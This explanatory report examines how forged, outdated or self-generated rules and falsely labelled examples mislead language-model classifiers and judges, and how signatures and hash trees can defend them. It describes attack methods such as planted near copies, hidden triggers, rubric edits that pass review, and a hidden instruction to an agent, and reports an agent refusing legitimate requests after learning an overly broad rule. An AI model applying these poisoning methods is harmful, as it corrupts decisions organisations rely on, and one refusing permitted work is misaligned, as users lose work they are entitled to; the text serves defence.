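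The researchers also swapped correct definitions among the labels. GPT-4's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on the sentence task, but it fell by about half, from 0.35 to 0.17, on a task that sorted posts by aspects of mental health. The researchers suggest that models depend more on supplied definitions in specialised fields because they learned less about those fields in training. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the smaller models were less consistent. Swapping the definitions did not change Mistral 7B's score on hate speech.

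Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found much stronger resistance in small open models. For three collections of political texts, they attached each definition to a different label, in ten arrangements. On news reports of protests, Mistral 7B gave the label that matched the new definition 10.75% of the time and the original label 55.8% of the time. On party platforms, with 49 categories, the figures were 3.24% and 30.25%. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, also gave the original label more often, by 57% to 24.5% on a smaller sample of the protest reports.

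This result is only partly reassuring, because the test made resistance easy. The labels kept their names, so a model that found the definition of a march under the label "rally" might fall back on the ordinary meaning of the word. Mishra and colleagues note that they tested whether models accept new pairings of labels and definitions, not whether they accept new boundaries between categories. A model has less reason to resist the false Rule 12, which leaves "Internal" and "Confidential" with their usual meanings and moves one group of documents from one category to the other.

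Some apparent resistance to false rules is just a failure to respond to changes in the prompt. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked Qwen2.5 7B whether answers to health questions met a written criterion, then reversed the criterion and asked again. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by one model and 32.2% for answers written by another. When they kept the criterion and replaced a satisfactory answer with an unsatisfactory one, the verdict still flipped in only 37.7% of cases. The model often failed to respond to either kind of change, so it wasn't specifically holding to the true criterion. Errors by the model that wrote the reversed criteria and answers may explain some of these failures, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

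The numbers on a scale can influence a model in a similar way. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes tests that reversed the numbering of a scoring scale but kept the description of each level. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, no judge was fully immune to the change. If someone reversed the numbering of a company's sensitivity levels, the model could classify some documents by the new numbering and others by the old.

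Ignoring rules is not a useful defence, because a model that gives little weight to rules will ignore true ones as well as false ones. The company would then lose the main benefit of keeping guidance outside the model.

### Small edits that pass a quality check

The best evidence on subtle edits comes from models that act as judges, which compare or score the output of other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the material to assess, C is the context, including criteria and examples, and R is the verdict. A labelling model fits the same definition, with a document as X, the guidance as C and a category as R. It is therefore reasonable to expect related weaknesses, but the rates below come from judges choosing between two answers, not from models labelling documents.

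Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, altered only the rubric, the written criteria that a judge applies. They looked for a rubric that would keep the judge's agreement with human choices steady on the benchmark used to approve the rubric but lower it on a separate target set. A second model rewrote the rubric over several rounds, and the researchers kept the rewrites that came closest to doing both. They needed small labeled samples from both sets, but no access to the judge's weights and no control over the answers it compared.

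| Task, with Qwen3 14B as judge | Benchmark, original rubric | Benchmark, altered rubric | Target, original rubric | Target, altered rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more helpful answer | 72.8% | 73.2% | 61.9% | 52.4% |
| Choosing the less harmful answer | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

These are the largest drops among four pairs of datasets. In both cases, anyone approving the rubric by its benchmark score would have seen a slight improvement. The altered criteria also looked sensible. One gave more weight to short answers, and another treated refusing to engage as the safest response. In blind comparisons, human reviewers and two language models tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals. The reviewers were judging quality and had no reason to suspect sabotage, as would normally be true of someone approving a rubric.

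The damage was not limited to the judge that the researchers used to develop the rubrics. On the harmlessness task, the same altered rubric lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy from 82.2% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 73.1% to 54.3%. If a company uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, and both read the same false rule, they may make the same mistake.

Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. Showing the judge examples that had been decided correctly reduced the 27.9-point loss to 25.3 points, and a majority vote of three judges reduced it to 25.7. Checking the rubric against an additional benchmark left it at 27.9. The additional benchmark roughly halved the loss on the two helpfulness tasks. A test set helps only if it includes the kind of item that the edit affects, and earnings drafts make up only 1% of documents at the invented company.

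Harm also occurred without an attacker. When the researchers generated new rubrics without feedback about performance, the benchmark score on the first helpfulness task rose slightly, but target accuracy fell from 61.9% to 57.2%. An editor who rewrites a rule for clarity could accidentally cause the same harm.

False labels can affect models trained on them even if the rubric that produced them is later corrected. The researchers trained chat models on the judge's choices and had another model compare the results. Models trained on choices made with the altered rubric won between 23.9% and 43.1% of comparisons against models trained on choices made with the original. By analogy, if a company used its labelled documents to train a cheaper classifier, correcting Rule 12 afterwards would not correct the classifier.

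### Outdated rules and unreliable dates

An outdated rule doesn't have to be forged, because it was once approved. An attacker can restore an old version, or a server can fail to update. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured the effect of outdated documents using 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed. It counted only cases in which a model answered correctly without help and then answered wrongly after reading an outdated document.

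The document overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's when the prompt didn't tell the models to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A labelling host gives a similar instruction, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to classification, though the study tested question answering. With the instruction, the share of correct answers overturned across four open models ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine.

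Outdated documents misled better models too. GPT-5.5, a version from April 2026, answered 83 medical questions correctly, but no longer answered 74 of them correctly after reading one outdated document. Recognising that a document was old didn't reliably help. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but still got 35 of 53 questions wrong when given the outdated document. It also labelled 39 of 87 current recommendations as superseded, so it was poor at telling outdated recommendations from current ones.

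The wording of the date information made a large difference. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document on two dates, one before the recommendation changed and one after. A model was correct if it used the document on the earlier date and rejected it on the later one. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly for 6 of 50 documents and Llama 3.1 70B for 7. When the prompt stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, the counts rose to 50 and 47. The 7B and 8B models improved much less. A rule should therefore state plainly the period in which it applies, because a model given only a publication date has to work that out.

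The researchers also tried choosing the newer document before the model saw anything. In an idealised test, with correct dates attached, a rule that preferred recent documents cut errors from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. A more realistic test offered one current and two outdated documents for each question and ranked them by a score:

score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + bonus

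Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the document and the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. A document gets a bonus of 0.1 if it has explicit wording about replacing earlier advice. With correct dates, this scoring reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. With no dates, the changes were small, and one made the results worse. With wrong dates, the system never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

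Preferring recent rules protects against outdated rules much better than against forged ones. In the formula, going from the oldest year to the newest adds 0.5 to the score, as much as a full point of cosine similarity, so a false date can easily outweigh the content. The formula also uses only the year, so two versions of Rule 12 from the same year would get equal credit for recency. And an attacker who can write to the guidance store can probably change the date along with the text.

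### Rules that a system writes for itself

Some systems write their own rules from experience, so an attacker can influence a rule without access to the store. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. After each task, one model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, another model writes a security rule to prevent a repeat, and SED retrieves that rule for later tasks.

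The researchers set up a simulated office chat service and hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent followed the instruction, and SED correctly identified the harm. But the rule it wrote often treated adding people as dangerous in itself, when the danger was in following a request from untrusted content.

They then gave the agent, which ran on the Nemotron model, five legitimate requests to add or invite people in each of ten runs. Without the poisoned episode, the agent completed all 50 tasks. After that one episode, it completed 18 of 50 and refused at least one request in every run. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and SED still blocked all 60 injection attempts, so anyone monitoring only security would have concluded that the defence was working perfectly. The effect was milder in a second batch of ten runs, where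 the agent completed 52% of legitimate tasks.

The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. Three other models, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did not obey it, so SED had nothing harmful to learn from. Five direct attacks on SED also failed. For example, adding many entries did not stop the search from finding a useful rule, because it ranked rules by relevance, and forged reports of harm did not mislead the judging model in any of ten attempts. Even without an attacker, the judging model sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful, and those mistakes could also produce overly broad rules.

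SED controls actions, so extending the result to document labels is an inference. Suppose the invented company lets a model write a new rule after each leak. After an earnings spreadsheet leaks, the model writes a rule that labels all spreadsheets Confidential. The rule exposes no secrets, but it stops staff from opening ordinary spreadsheets such as the holiday rota.

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to keep such rules narrow. The first gave the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate action alongside the harmful one. The second checked whether each proposed rule distinguished trusted from untrusted requests, tried it on eight invented legitimate requests, and returned it to be narrowed if it was too broad. The share of tasks completed rose from 52% to 82% with the first method and 88% with the second. On another model, gpt-oss-120b, the first method did better, 72% to 60%. Neither method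 restored full performance, partly because the agent sometimes refused legitimate requests even when the rule clearly allowed them. For document labels, the equivalent check would be to try each new rule on documents it shouldn't affect.

### When training protects the model

A model can resist a false rule when the rule conflicts with something it learned in training. For example, GPT-4 refused to use plainly wrong definitions in the sentence task. In their question-answering tests, Zhao and colleagues also included a defence that compares the retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge before answering. It cut the false correction's success rate from 82% to 30% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 46% on HotpotQA. A defence that only prompted the model to reason through the passages left the rates at 71% and 75%.

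That protection is limited even where the model knows the right answer. In the outdated-document study, every overturned answer was one the model had just given correctly. The protection can also work against the company. Mishra and colleagues found that additional training on the original labels made models 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points more likely to keep those labels after the definitions changed. Like Class-RAG's trained classifier, such a model would resist both false and genuine changes.

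A model's training probably gives less protection against a false rule when the rule is specific to one organisation, though no experiment here tested this directly. Training data don't show where a particular company draws the line between Internal and Confidential, so the model has little to compare an altered version with. The better results for supplied definitions in specialised tasks also suggest this.

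Other false rules are probably worse than Rule 12. Models are trained on a lot of text about insider trading, so one might not follow a rule that opens unpublished earnings to all staff, especially if the host lets it send doubtful cases to a person. But suppose another rule makes every document about "Project Heron" Confidential because the name refers to a planned takeover. If someone changes that rule to Internal, the model can't detect the error, because only the original rule explained the name.

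## What happens when the past examples carry false labels?

A false label can mislead a model even when the stored document's text is genuine. If someone relabels last quarter's earnings draft as Internal, Rule 12 stays the same, but the prompt contains a precedent that contradicts it.

### How a model learns from examples in its prompt

The invented company's prompt contains five earlier documents, each followed by its label, and then the new draft with no label. A language model predicts what text comes next. Its training data included a great many lists and forms in which similar entries had similar endings, so it tends to give more probability to a label that followed similar documents earlier in the prompt. The model's answer is the label y with the highest value of

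p(y | instruction, rules, x₁, y₁, …, x₅, y₅, x)

where x₁ to x₅ are the past documents, y₁ to y₅ are their labels, and x is the new draft. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the examples affect only this one decision. Changing y₁ changes the probabilities, and the model can compare the false label only with the rest of the prompt and with what it learned in training.

### Why a near copy is the best example to plant

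In a similarity search, an exact copy of the new document has a distance of 0 and a cosine of 1, so nothing can rank above it. Someone who submits a document knows its text and can plant a copy among the past examples first. Other attackers have to guess the text, but office documents are often predictable. Next quarter's earnings draft will probably reuse last quarter's headings and most of its wording, so a copy of the old draft with new figures should rank near the top.

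Retrieval also concentrates the false labels in the prompt. Three planted records would be 0.01% of a library of 30,000 examples, but they could be three of the five examples in the prompt, replacing three genuine ones.

Suppose all five examples retrieved for an earnings draft are normally labelled Confidential. A simple majority vote would still classify the draft as Confidential if one example were falsely labelled Internal, but would change to Internal if three were. CaseLaw, the system at Xiaohongshu, counts votes this way. A language model doesn't have to follow the majority, so it might choose Internal after one false label, or still choose Confidential after three because Rule 12 and its training favour that label.

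### Planted copies in models that read tables

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the effect of planted copies on two models, TabICL and TabPFN. These models work in a way comparable to a language model that classifies from retrieved examples, since they take a set of labelled rows and a new row and predict the missing label without retraining. But they read tables of numbers and are not language models, so the results can't be used to predict how often a document's label would flip.

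Alparslan used 30 public datasets with two categories each and gave the models up to 2,400 labelled rows at a time. The attack replaced one to five of those rows with exact copies of the row to be classified, all with the wrong label. A control test used the same copies with the true label. The results cover only rows that a model had classified correctly before the attack, about 1,300 of 1,480 for each of the two models. The table shows the average share of these rows whose classification flipped. The table also includes three conventional models, which Alparslan retrained from scratch on each altered set.

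| False copies | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

The false label, rather than the presence of a copy, caused the flips. Copies with the true label flipped only one row in all the tests, and a single such copy corrected 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's.

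Older models therefore also follow false labels, and random forests do so to an extreme degree. Logistic regression resisted them, but it was also the least accurate of the five models to begin with. With TabICL and TabPFN, however, a false row affects the next prediction without a training run, and the attacker can delete the row afterwards.

Results for individual datasets differed widely from the averages. One false copy flipped no rows in a dataset of pulsar observations and every row in a dataset of brain recordings. Of the few rows that five false copies did not flip, most had a genuine duplicate with the true label among the other rows. Genuine duplicates gave the best protection in these tests, although CaseLaw's designers advise against storing many near-identical cases because they could share an error.

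The attack hardly affected other rows. Alparslan measured performance on them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the two categories and 0.5 for chance. The AUC changed by at most 0.001, averaged over the datasets. A company that monitored only overall accuracy would have seen nothing unusual.

### Two routes to a flip

TabPFN classifies a new row by a weighted vote. It gives each labelled row a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of the wrong category is the sum of the weights on rows with that label. When one identical copy of the new row was planted with a false label, it held an average of only 31% of the weight in the cases where the classification flipped. The copy also made genuine, correctly labelled rows from the wrong category seem more relevant, raising their combined weight from 11% to 45%, which gave that category a majority.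 With three copies, the planted rows held 72% of the weight and could usually decide the vote alone.

TabICL converts the new row into an embedding and classifies it from that. When the classification flipped, the false copy had turned the embedding towards the average of the wrong category. About 1 of the 25 nearest genuine rows had that category's label before the attack, and about 21 did afterwards. The averages of the two categories barely moved, because the false copy was only one row among hundreds.

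Both routes show why counting labels can underestimate the danger: a single false example can change how a model uses the true ones. Alparslan describes this as sound inference from forged evidence, because the models treated the false copies like any other observation. These measurements describe what changed inside the models but don't prove that the changes caused the flips.

### Checking for duplicates

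An exact copy is the easiest form of this attack to detect. Alparslan tested a check that, before each prediction, looks for labelled rows identical to the new one. It found every planted row without a model or a threshold. On clean data, it flagged 2% of rows on average. Most datasets had almost no flagged rows, but one with many repeated medical records had 29%. A flag is therefore a reason to look at the prediction, but it doesn't prove an attack.

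A labelling service could run the same check on the examples it retrieves, but an attacker could avoid it by changing one word or date. Searching for near copies would catch more but also raise more false alarms, because the server is supposed to return similar documents. Searching only for near copies with different labels would be more selective. In Alparslan's clean data, only one of the 30 datasets contained exact duplicates with conflicting labels. However, this narrower check would miss a planted example with no genuine counterpart.

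Alparslan's models also read the whole table, while the invented company's model reads five retrieved examples. An exact copy would certainly be among the five and would have to outweigh only four others. But those four would be the next most similar documents in the library and might count for more than the average row. The study leaves this case for future work.

### Scattered errors and hidden triggers

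False labels do much less damage when they aren't aimed at a particular new record. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) gave TabICL and an earlier version of TabPFN 2,000 labelled records of network traffic and asked them to separate attacks from harmless activity. They had relabelled some of the attack records as harmless. On one of their two datasets, both models classified more than 99% of records correctly when 10% of the labels were false. When 20% were false, TabPFN classified 98.9% correctly and TabICL 88.2%.

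The researchers then tried a hidden trigger, a mark that an attacker puts on a few stored examples and later on the items they want misclassified. They set certain values to an extreme number in 10 of the 2,000 records and labelled those records harmless. Between 96% and 100% of new attack records with the same mark then passed as harmless. Accuracy on unmarked records stayed above 99% even when a fifth of the stored records had the mark. At the invented company, the mark might be an unusual phrase in the footer of a few documents labelled Internal.

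Ten records with a shared mark thus gave an attacker more control than 200 scattered errors. A third attack, which could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled borderline records, did no consistent harm. Nassiri and colleagues also report that XGBoost, a conventional model, was immune to the false labels and the trigger, but they trained it on clean data, so the comparison is weak evidence that it resists such attacks.

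### What earlier studies of language models found

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Min and colleagues in which random example labels barely reduced language models' accuracy. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format and the possible answers. Yoo and colleagues (2022) and Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that the labels did matter under some conditions.

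Random labels are a mild test, because many of them are right by chance and the wrong ones don't form a pattern. Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently reversed the labels, marking positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) summarises their finding that very large models could eventually adopt the reversed meanings but smaller ones could not.

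Triggers can work in language models even if every example is correctly labeled, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" to some of the negative film reviews in a prompt. The model then tended to classify any new review containing that sentence as negative. Across three datasets, this attack and a variant that used the prompt's wording as the trigger succeeded 95% of the time on average against OPT, a family of models from 2022. The attacker needed to control the examples and, for the sentence trigger, the new review as well.

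### Reversed and unanimous labels in recent small models

More recent experiments contradict the idea that labels hardly matter. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Given eight correctly labelled film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of new reviews correctly. With all eight labels reversed, it scored 47.4%. Reversing just one label lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 percentage points on such tasks. *Learn to Select* (2025) also reports that reversed labels substantially harmed Qwen2.5 7B's performance, though less when the task was to separate subjective from objective sentences.

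A score near 47% means the model followed the false labels for about half of the reviews and its own knowledge for the rest. Even eight examples that all carried false labels did not fully override what it had learned about the words "positive" and "negative". As with false rules, the model's prior knowledge probably protects a company's own categories less.

Liu gave models eight examples that all had the same label, which was wrong for the item being tested. In six models of up to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 12% or less when sorting descriptions of cats and dogs. Qwen3 8B scored 42% with seven misleading labels and 0% with eight. The model seems to treat the labels in the prompt as the complete list of possible answers, so one example with the other label makes a large difference. In one small Llama model, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers nearly every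 time, but the later layers replaced it.

These were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. In one instruction-trained model, the usual chat format reduced the effect to 18 points. The result still matters for retrieval because similar documents usually have the same label, so a similarity search may return five examples with the same label even when no one has attacked the system. A host could reduce this risk by fetching examples from each category, as Meta's Class-RAG does.

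A large majority of correct examples doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used tasks that a model can solve only from its examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. They corrupted one of up to eight examples. Accuracy in four small models fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. On the arithmetic task, 81% of the answers that Qwen3 4B changed from right to wrong followed the corrupted example. The drop in accuracy also depended on that example's position, although position should have made no difference.

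### Tests on current text classifiers

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, November 2026) provides the evidence closest to the case of a labelling service. A decision model takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Bodner tested eight decision models and one chat model. Most of the work was on Jev, from the company TypeSafe.

In one case from a set of customer questions to a bank, Jev chose the wrong topic, a failed top-up, with 68% probability when it had no examples. After Bodner added three similar questions with correct labels, it chose the right topic with 99% probability. When the same three questions had wrong labels, it chose a pending top-up with 82% probability.

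In a larger test, Jev saw three correctly labelled examples and classified about 92% of the items correctly. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points when one example was given a false label, by 11.4 when two were, and by 38.2 when all three were. Jev still classified 54% of the items correctly with three false labels, so it was not simply copying the majority label. These items were easy, and three false labels lowered accuracy by 49.5 and 60.6 points on two other sets.

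A false label removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for a wrong one. To separate these effects, Bodner compared relabelling examples with deleting them. When all three examples were changed, relabelling lowered performance by 27.6 points more than deletion did. Three examples with the same wrong label lowered performance by 20.2 points more than three with different wrong labels. An attacker who wants earnings drafts marked Internal would naturally give all the planted examples that label. Bodner advises dropping an example when a person has judged it doubtful, because a missing example does less harm than a wrong one.

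Bodner then put errors into the whole library and let the search select examples as usual. With 30% of the labels wrong, Jev lost 3.9 points if the wrong labels were random and 7.0 if they named a similar category. Six other decision models lost 12.6 points on average from similar-category errors, and four of them did worse than with no examples. A library with 10% of its labels wrong in this way was still worth using, since Jev lost only 1.8 points from the errors and the examples added 8.1 overall.

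False labels harmed Jev's results most on items where it was less confident. When 30% of the library's labels were wrong, its score fell by 15.5 points on items where its probability without examples had been between 0.5 and 0.8, and by 5.3 points where it had been higher. This helps explain why one false label did little harm on easy items, while losses were large in Jiao and colleagues' tests, where the models had no prior information about the task. One false label among five examples would probably change the classification of few earnings drafts, because a model already associates unpublished earnings with secrecy. It could change many more classifications of documents about Project Heron if the examples were the model's only evidence that the name is sensitive.

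Correcting a random tenth of the library regained only 0.7 points, and correcting the tenth that the search returned most often regained only 1.0. Those errors were accidental and widely spread. Bodner notes that someone can cause the same harm deliberately by planting near copies with wrong labels. An audit of a tenth of the library could easily miss three such copies.

### Conveying a policy by rules or by examples

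If false examples are this harmful, a company might prefer to rely on rules alone. In September 2026, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared rules with past examples in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They collected 4,000 posts from the social platform Bluesky and labelled them by hand. One set of prompts contained Bluesky's policy, which is about 3,000 words long. The other contained past decisions, with ten posts for each type of violation and ten safe ones.

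The best results with rules and with examples were almost equal. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with rules and 0.59 with examples, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Only about 27 of the posts were unsafe, so small differences between these scores mean little. Rules were more practical because the examples included images that the model had to process every time. The open model Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with examples than with rules, and labelling the posts with Gemini cost 2.7 times as much.

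The researchers also compared ways of choosing examples. The most typical posts of each category generally worked best, and the posts most similar to the new one worked much worse because the models then flagged too many posts. But on other tasks, Bodner found that the most similar examples beat a fixed set by 3.2 points, so a company should test both methods on its own documents.

A fixed set of examples has a security advantage that neither study examined. A planted copy can't get into the prompt by resembling a new document, and a person can review 100 examples much more easily than 30,000. But anyone who changed the fixed set would influence every decision.

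Majumdar and colleagues judged that about one in six of the posts Bluesky had flagged did not break its policy. They drew their examples from posts flagged by the same service, which suggests that models can tolerate a fair number of ordinary labeling errors.

### When the rules and the examples disagree

Majumdar and colleagues tested rules and examples separately, so their results don't show which a model would follow when the two conflict. They would conflict at the invented company if Rule 12 were intact and three of the five examples marked earnings drafts Internal, and no experiment described here tests that case.

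Krishna Kumar's tests come fairly close to this case. The prompt asked the model to classify the sentiment of a review, and the reversed examples contradicted the ordinary meaning of that request. Neither the instruction nor the examples fully determined the model's answers. Rule 12 might have more influence than that instruction did, because it states a criterion, while the instruction only named the categories.

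The layout of the prompt can also affect how much harm false labels do. On Jev, they did more harm when they all named the same wrong category than when they named different ones. This extra harm was about twice as large when the examples were inside the descriptions of the options as when they were in a separate block. Three of the six other models showed the same tendency and two showed the opposite, so a company can't assume that one layout is safer. *Poisoned into Action* (2026) describes other tests on Jev that kept the policy rules fixed and varied the supplied evidence. Those results also differed widely depending on where the evidence appeared in the input.

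The host's fixed instruction could give rules priority over examples, which is sensible but probably not a dependable defence. In a test of routing customer messages, Bodner added a one-line claim that the wrong team was the right one, and accuracy fell from 87% to 33%. Three defences that relied on wording or on separating the claim from the message failed against a search through 100 variants of the attack. Bodner put the claims in the item being classified, not in the guidance, but they were also false evidence that a warning failed to counteract.

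Models' replies also rarely mention a conflict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models contradictory instructions. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged. Models may handle a conflict between a rule and an example differently, but the invented company has made a warning even less likely by asking for a single word. The model could flag the disagreement between Rule 12 and the examples only if the company's host offered a fourth answer, such as "Refer to a person".

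## How can the system check that guidance is approved, current and complete?

The host can detect altered guidance by comparing each record it receives with the version the company approved. It also needs to check whether the company has since withdrawn that record and whether the server left out another relevant record.

### From a hash to a signed list

The simplest check is to store a content hash beside each record. When the host receives Rule 12, it hashes the text and compares the result with the stored hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes and is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash. This check catches disk errors and careless edits, but someone who controls the server can get around it by replacing both the rule and its hash.

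A secret key helps the system detect tampering. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a design in which an administrator uses a secret key to compute a code for each public entry. If the code later fails to match, the system treats the entry as tampered with and rolls it back. But the same key creates and checks the codes, so any program that can check a code can also forge one. Digital signatures avoid this problem because a program can check them with only the public key, which can't create signatures.

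The invented company could therefore have its publishing program list the hash of every approved record and sign the list. The private key should stay on a separate machine that neither the guidance server nor the database administrator can use. When Rule 12 arrives, the host checks the list's signature, hashes the text it received and compares the result with the entry for Rule 12. If the server, or an administrator who bypassed the publishing program, changed even one word, the hashes won't match, and neither of them can sign a replacement list.

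The hash has to cover everything that affects the decision. If it covers only a past example's text, an attacker can change the label without changing the hash. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a suitable format for training data, which hashes each sample's identifier and label together with the hashes of its files, so changing a single label changes the result. A guidance record should also include the dates when it takes effect and expires, so that the host can drop expired rules itself. This is safer than relying on the model to work out from the dates whether a rule applies, which Ahmed and colleagues' models often failed to do.

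The host should hash exactly the text that it puts in the prompt, which should also be the text that the approver read.

### Old guidance with a valid signature

A signature on last year's list is still valid this year, so an attacker who controls the server can save the old list with its matching records and return them after the company has replaced both.

The host can prevent the simplest form of this attack by remembering the highest version number it has accepted and rejecting anything lower. But this check doesn't detect a server that keeps sending the current version and withholds the next one. An expiry date exposes that, because the host stops accepting the list once the date has passed. The company then has to sign a fresh copy regularly, even when no rule has changed.

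A shorter expiry period limits how long a server can hide a rule change, but it requires more frequent signing. Suppose the company tightens Rule 12 and the server withholds the change. With a one-day expiry, up to 200 earnings drafts could be labelled under the old wording, while a one-hour expiry would limit this to about eight. But if the signing machine fails, a host with a one-hour limit has to stop labelling within the hour. Frequent signing also requires keeping a key on a machine that is always connected, where it is easier to steal.

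The Update Framework, the established design for secure software updates, uses several keys to deal with this. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues described it in 2010, and it now has four main roles. The last two columns of this table show how the invented company might apply them.

| Role | What it signs | Key holder | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Five senior staff, any three of whom can sign, with keys kept offline | A year |
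| Targets | The hashes of the approved records | Approvers, two signatures needed | Three months |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the targets lists | Publishing program | A week |
| Timestamp | The number and hash of the latest snapshot | A small signing service | A day |

The host first fetches the timestamp, a very small file. If the timestamp lists a newer snapshot, the host fetches the snapshot file, then the lists of hashes and finally the records. For each signed file, it checks the signatures and the expiry date and confirms that the version number has not gone down. The snapshot file prevents the server from combining this month's examples with last month's rules. The host can also require all copies of the guidance server to answer from the same snapshot, which exposes differences between them.

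Dividing the keys limits what a thief can do with one of them. A thief with the timestamp key can keep the host at its present snapshot for up to a week, until the snapshot file expires, but can't forge a rule. A thief with one approver's key still needs a second approver's key to forge a rule. After a theft, the root key holders sign a new set of keys, and hosts that receive it stop accepting the stolen key.

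*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) applies similar ideas to offline question-answering devices that receive their documents in signed packs. The device checks that the signatures and hashes are valid, that the pack directly follows the last one it installed, and that the changes match a declared list. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, these and related checks rejected all 12 structural attacks the researchers tried.

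For classification guidance, their design would need to require signatures from several editors for additions, as it already does for changes and deletions. It lets the holder of a single content key add passages. In a library of past examples, an addition can do as much harm as a change, because a planted near copy with a false label goes straight into the prompt.

### Checking one record out of a million

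For a million past examples, a signed list of hashes takes up 32 megabytes. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the host check one example without the whole list. The publishing program hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left hash ‖ right hash)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The program repeats this, halving the number of hashes each time, until one is left, and signs only this top hash. Changing any record changes its hash and every hash computed from it, including the top one.

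To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the server sends the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. The host hashes the record, combines the result with the first neighbour, then with the second, and continues to the top. If its final result equals the signed top hash, the record is genuine. A tree of a million records needs 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

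Proofs for several records can share hashes. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 12 records in which proving seven of them together takes four extra hashes, the same number as proving one.

A hash tree is probably unnecessary at the invented company. With 30,000 examples, each proof would need 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. Five examples for each of 20,000 documents would require 48 megabytes of proofs a day if the proofs shared no hashes. The full list of hashes is less than one megabyte, and the host needs it only once per snapshot. A tree becomes useful for a much larger library, or for a host that can't store the list.

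A Merkle tree can also help locate damage. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) describes giving each column of a table its own branch. If labels and texts had separate branches, a mismatch would show which of them had changed.

### Genuine records chosen to mislead

These checks don't stop the server from choosing which genuine records to return. Suppose the library contains five press releases announcing past quarterly results, all correctly labelled Public. They share most of their headings and phrases with the new earnings draft. A compromised server could return those five and omit Rule 12. Every record would be approved, current and validly signed, but the prompt would contain five precedents for Public and nothing against it.

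The experiments described so far don't show how often this would work. Genuine borderline records did no consistent harm in Nassiri and colleagues' tests, but their models read 2,000 records at a time. An attacker who picks all five examples and removes the rule has much more influence over the prompt.

For rules, the signed list can include an index that assigns rules to each kind of document, such as Rules 3, 12 and 40 for anything from the finance department, so the host doesn't rely on the server to select them. The host looks up the department, requests each rule by its identifier and holds the document until all of them arrive, which lets it detect a missing rule. The method also suits customs classification, because the legal notes belong to numbered sections and chapters, so the host can identify the notes it needs for each possible heading.

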